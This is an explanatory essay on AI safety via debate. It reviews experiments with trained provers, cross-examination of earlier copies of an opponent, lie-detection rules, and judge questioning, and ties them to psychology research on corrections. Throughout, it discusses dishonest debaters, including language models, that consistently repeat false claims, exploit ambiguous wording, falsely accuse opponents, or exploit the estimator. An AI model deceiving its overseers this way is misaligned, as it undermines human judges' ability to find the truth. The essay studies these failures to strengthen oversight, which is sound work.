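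The guarantee for an honest prover also depends on stability, which means that small errors about individual subclaims can't change the answer much. If the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong answer must be at most ρε for some modest number ρ. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps to be true has a ρ of 20. A correct but unstable argument, such as a long mathematical proof, may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable. They have also corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

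### A first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used this protocol to train language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as one-billion-parameter Llama models, and larger models checked the final subclaims in place of a human judge. After every round of debates, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the results of these checks. The prover trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

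Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 0.6, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest trained for four days.

Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models settled on strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information. Their results also fit a simpler description, that the prover barely trained. It had at most 20 updates in 100 rounds, while the models in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment needed at least 700 steps before their scores rose quickly. Guan and Hou don't think the failure refutes the theory. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find, but small models, noisy checks and short training could explain the failure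 just as well.

In the printed transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave most of them a probability near 50%. Guan and Hou point out that nothing in the training stopped the prover from offering redundant subclaims, but they didn't measure how often the prover did so.

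## Do cross-examination and rebuttal make repetition costly?

Cross-examination discourages repetition when a debater has no support for its claim or keeps changing what the claim means. It does much less to discourage a debater from repeating one false claim consistently, unless the judge can check that claim against evidence. The experiments also suggest that judges benefit more from hearing an informed opposing debater than from being able to ask questions.

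### What a question adds to a rebuttal

In the ferry debate, Debater B's rebuttal tells the judge that 212 passengers were aboard, but Debater A can ignore it and say "too many people aboard" again. In cross-examination, one debater questions the other, who must answer and is held to those answers. B could ask, "How many people were aboard, and where is that in the report?" If A gives a number above 300, B can show that it contradicts the report. If A says 212, it has conceded that the ferry was within its licence. If A doesn't answer, repeating the claim looks like evasion.

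In the simple model of a judge who adds up arguments, A gains from repeating a claim when *rw* − *c* > *v*. A question can lower *w*, the weight of the claim, by showing that nothing supports it, and can raise *c*, the credibility that A loses by repeating it. In the earlier worked example, with *r* = 0.2, restating the best claim was worth 0.07 more than using the spare point. If half of judges notice that A has dodged a question, a penalty of only 0.14 from those judges is enough to remove the incentive to repeat. That penalty would move an undecided judge from 50% to 46.5%.

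B can also ask A what the claim means. "Overloaded" might mean that the ferry carried more people than its licence allowed, or that too many of them stood on the upper deck and made it top-heavy. The count of 212 refutes only the first meaning. Until B asks which one A means, A can switch to whichever meaning B isn't attacking, and each restatement makes the claim seem to have survived another objection.

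### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Michael and colleagues built on earlier debate experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) at OpenAI, in which people argued about simple but counterintuitive physics problems. In the early debates, which had little structure, a dishonest debater could avoid answering a question by pretending not to understand it and asking another. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The debaters often restated their most compelling point in slightly different words instead of narrowing the disagreement.

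This is direct evidence that people repeat themselves in debates when the rules let them, though the researchers didn't test whether repetition won verdicts. The researchers responded by making the debaters follow one disputed claim at a time, but dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. Suppose a debater claims there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four. The debater says that three lie between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each part sounds right when the judge looks at it alone, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

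Barnes and Christiano addressed this by letting each debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of what happened later, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the current argument. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the claim about two primes is false, and if it answers that 5 belongs in both ranges, the ranges overlap and the total is wrong. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote.

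In the ferry debate, B could question a copy of A made before A heard the passenger count. If the copy says that "overloaded" means more people than the licence allows, B can quote this when A later claims to have meant the upper deck. If the copy is evasive, B can quote the evasive answer too, and A will find it harder to rely on the claim afterwards.

A debater can also question several copies and look for contradictions. Suppose each copy independently gives one answer with probability *p* and a conflicting answer otherwise. The chance that at least two of *k* copies disagree is

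1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At *p* = 0.9, two copies disagree 18% of the time, five copies 41% and ten copies 65%. At *p* = 1 they never disagree, so a debater that always falsely says there were 320 people aboard will pass this test. Training could well push debaters towards this consistency, because contradicting themselves would lose them debates. B would then need the report to show that 320 is wrong.

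Consistency still helps B, because A must commit to a specific claim that B can attack. In the idealised mathematical version of debate, requiring consistency extends the method to problems whose full solutions are far too long for the judge to read. It doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, though, because consistent answers won't reveal a flaw that neither debater can find.

Cross-examination is difficult to run with human debaters because people can't be copied. The OpenAI researchers instead sometimes returned to an earlier point in a debate, fixed the disputed answer and replayed the rest, which relied on both debaters acting in good faith. AI debaters are easy to copy, but training them might be unstable, since each would have an incentive to surprise its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. The researchers reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several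 examples, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### If one exposed falsehood loses the debate

The original proposal by Irving and colleagues was stricter about false claims. As Michael and colleagues describe it, judges should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. If B shows that A's passenger number is false, A loses, however good its other arguments are.

Under this rule, restating a false claim is risky for A because it gives B another chance to expose the flaw. Suppose the judge is undecided and hasn't noticed the flaw. At *r* = 0.2, restating a claim worth 0.6 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. If restating it also adds more than about a 6% chance that the judge notices the flaw, A is better off not repeating the claim.

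The rule works only if judges can tell that a debater has lied. Michael and colleagues dropped it because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes, and because a judge often can't be sure whether a statement was a lie. Instead, they asked judges to estimate which answer was correct. Judges still tended to decide strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, but this decision was sometimes wrong. In some debates the honest debater had misread the story, and in at least one the honest debater had lied, thinking it would help. Dishonest debaters could also persuade a judge that the honest one had lied.

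A debater trained under the one-flaw rule would therefore have a strong incentive to make false accusations. One of Arnesen and colleagues' trained debaters twice accused its opponent of inventing a genuine quotation. Under the one-flaw rule, the debate would have ended with a win for the accuser if the judge had believed the accusation. The rule might discourage debaters from repeating false claims about the question but encourage them to repeat false claims about their opponents.

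Making a debater lose for any false claim could also make early training harder. Barnes and Christiano told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, which is reasonable if training has already made honesty the best strategy. Before then, both debaters may say false things, and the rule gives them no clear reward for saying fewer. The less honest debater may still lose more often because it will usually be caught first, but deciding debates this way would also reward catching irrelevant slips.

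A milder rule would probably suit imperfect debaters better. If a debater repeats a claim without answering a relevant objection, the judge could disregard that claim but still consider the rest of the case. The debater would then gain nothing from repeating the claim, but wouldn't lose the debate over one honest mistake.

### When judges ask the questions

Several experiments have let the judge do the questioning. In Michael and colleagues' debates, people argued about a short story that the judge couldn't read. After each round, the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and either continue or stop. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the system highlighted as genuine.

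Khan and colleagues compared interactive debates, where the judge could comment after each round, with static debates, where the judge only read the finished transcript. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) let judges question two copies of GPT-4o about disputed COVID-19 claims over three rounds. The table gives the human judges' accuracy in all three experiments.

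| Experiment | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, static and interactive combined | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |

The consultants also faced questions, from the judge or, in Khan and colleagues' static version, from another model. Yet judges were usually about ten percentage points less accurate than in debates. The exception was in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers as a consultant. The other results suggest that questions from someone who doesn't know the subject can't replace an informed opponent.

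The judges' mistakes also support this. Judges' failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, and 74% in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. A judge who has never seen the inquiry report might ask A for more evidence, but wouldn't know to ask about the count of 212.

Khan and colleagues' comparison is the most direct test of whether the judge's questions help. Their human judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where the judge can ask questions. When a model asked the questions, every AI judge they tested was less accurate than in static debates. The experiment didn't vary how often debaters restated a claim, so questions could still help against repetition in particular. It also didn't test debaters questioning each other.

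### Did questioning stop debaters from repeating themselves?

Michael and colleagues measured how much of the quoted material had already appeared in the same session. For people, it was 3% in debates and 2% in consultancies, compared with 35% and 26% for GPT-4. Judges often said they struggled to get new quotations out of GPT-4 even when they asked, so their questions did not stop the model from repeating evidence.

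The rules that Michael and colleagues describe limit the length of speeches and quotations but don't forbid repetition. Each debater's score depended only on the final probability that the judge assigned to its answer. Human debaters faced no direct penalty for repeating a quotation either, but they rarely did it. They were mostly experienced competitive debaters and probably had better things to say.

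Khan and colleagues came closer to banning repetition. They told debaters in the prompt that there was "no advantage to repeating quotes" and that they should always introduce more. But the judge did not enforce this advice, and it covered only quotations, so a debater could follow it while restating the same conclusion in every round.

When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the honest debater had used its evidence poorly, often by repeating quotations it had already used. Weaker debaters also repeated quotations more often than stronger ones. This suggests that repetition was usually a sign of weak debating, but it doesn't show what would happen if a strong debater learned to repeat a claim at the right moment.

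Michael and colleagues did make repetition costly for the judge. If a judge gave the correct answer a final probability *p* after continuing the debate *t* times, the judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

One more round was therefore worthwhile only if it multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 1.035, for example raising it from 80% to 83%. A judge who expects only restatements should end the debate. This limits how much repetition the judge reads, but it doesn't penalize the debater who repeats itself. If that debater is ahead, ending early helps it.

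Letting judges stop a debate also caused mistakes. In 25% of wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases.

### When judges already have an opinion

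Rahman and colleagues' experiment is useful because its judges were already familiar with the topic. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

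The danger of unopposed false claims was clearest when consultants argued against judges who had started with the right answer. Only 49% of these judges still had it at the end. Judges who started out right were much less likely to change their minds in debates. Among those who were also highly confident, 13% switched to the wrong answer in debates, compared with 27% in consultancies.

The benefit was less certain for sceptics, who ended up 69.0% accurate with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that chance could explain. For judges with mainstream views, the figures were 71.1% and about 56%. Many of the judges had probably heard similar claims repeatedly before the experiment, so it is encouraging that debate improved accuracy at all. But Rahman and colleagues didn't measure how familiar each claim was, and we can't tell how much the judges' questions contributed to the improvement.

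### Does a rebuttal outlast the next restatement?

Psychologists have studied corrections more than debates. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and found that a correction greatly reduces the influence of a false claim but doesn't quite eliminate it. Corrections worked less well when people had heard the claim several times beforehand, and better when they came from the source of the claim.

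This gives B another reason to use cross-examination. A judge may discount B's correction because B wants to win, but if a copy of A admits that the ferry carried 212 people, the correction comes from A. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges treat such an admission like a retraction in a news report.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2011) varied how strongly people learned a false detail about an event and how strongly they learned its retraction. In one experiment, they did this by repeating each. When people had learned the false detail well, stronger retractions reduced its influence but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that when A repeats its claim, B may need to remind the judge of the rebuttal. The experiments don't test this directly, because the retraction came last, whereas A can restate its claim after B has spoken.

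B's rebuttal might backfire if naming the false claim makes it more familiar. Ian Skurnik and colleagues (2005) found that repeatedly telling older adults that a claim was false made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. Later experiments have mostly not found this effect. Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017) found that retractions worked better when they explicitly repeated the false claim, perhaps because readers could see what was wrong.

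An effect that appears only after days would matter little in a debate anyway. B should therefore name A's claim when first rebutting it, so that the judge connects the passenger count with the overloading. B has less reason to quote the claim again each time A repeats it.

Rebuttals may matter less to AI judges, since refutation barely affected the verdicts in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

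### How an honest debater should answer a restatement

Once B has rebutted a claim, it should usually point back to the rebuttal briefly and then make a new argument. B might say, "A has not answered the count of 212 in my first speech." In twelve words, this reminds the judge of the evidence and points out that A repeated the claim without answering the rebuttal.

In the simple model, a short reminder can be better than a full repetition because it leaves more words for new arguments. Suppose B has 40 words left and could use them for a new argument worth 0.3. If B instead uses them all to repeat its rebuttal, which is worth 0.6, it gains 0.12 at *r* = 0.2. Even if this also cancels the 0.12 that A gained from its restatement, the total benefit is 0.24, less than the new argument would add.

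A twelve-word reminder uses only 30% of the space. If shortening the new argument reduces its value in proportion, the reminder lowers that value by 0.09. The reminder is then worthwhile if it cancels at least three-quarters of the effect of A's restatement, or if it makes the judge trust A less. When B has no good argument left, B gives up less by using the space to explain the rebuttal again.

B should also explain it again if the judge seems to have missed it. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 38% of wrong verdicts involved a judge who overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Their debaters could see the judge's probabilities after every round. With the same feedback, B could check whether the passenger count had made any difference, but A could also check whether its last restatement had worked and decide whether to try it again.
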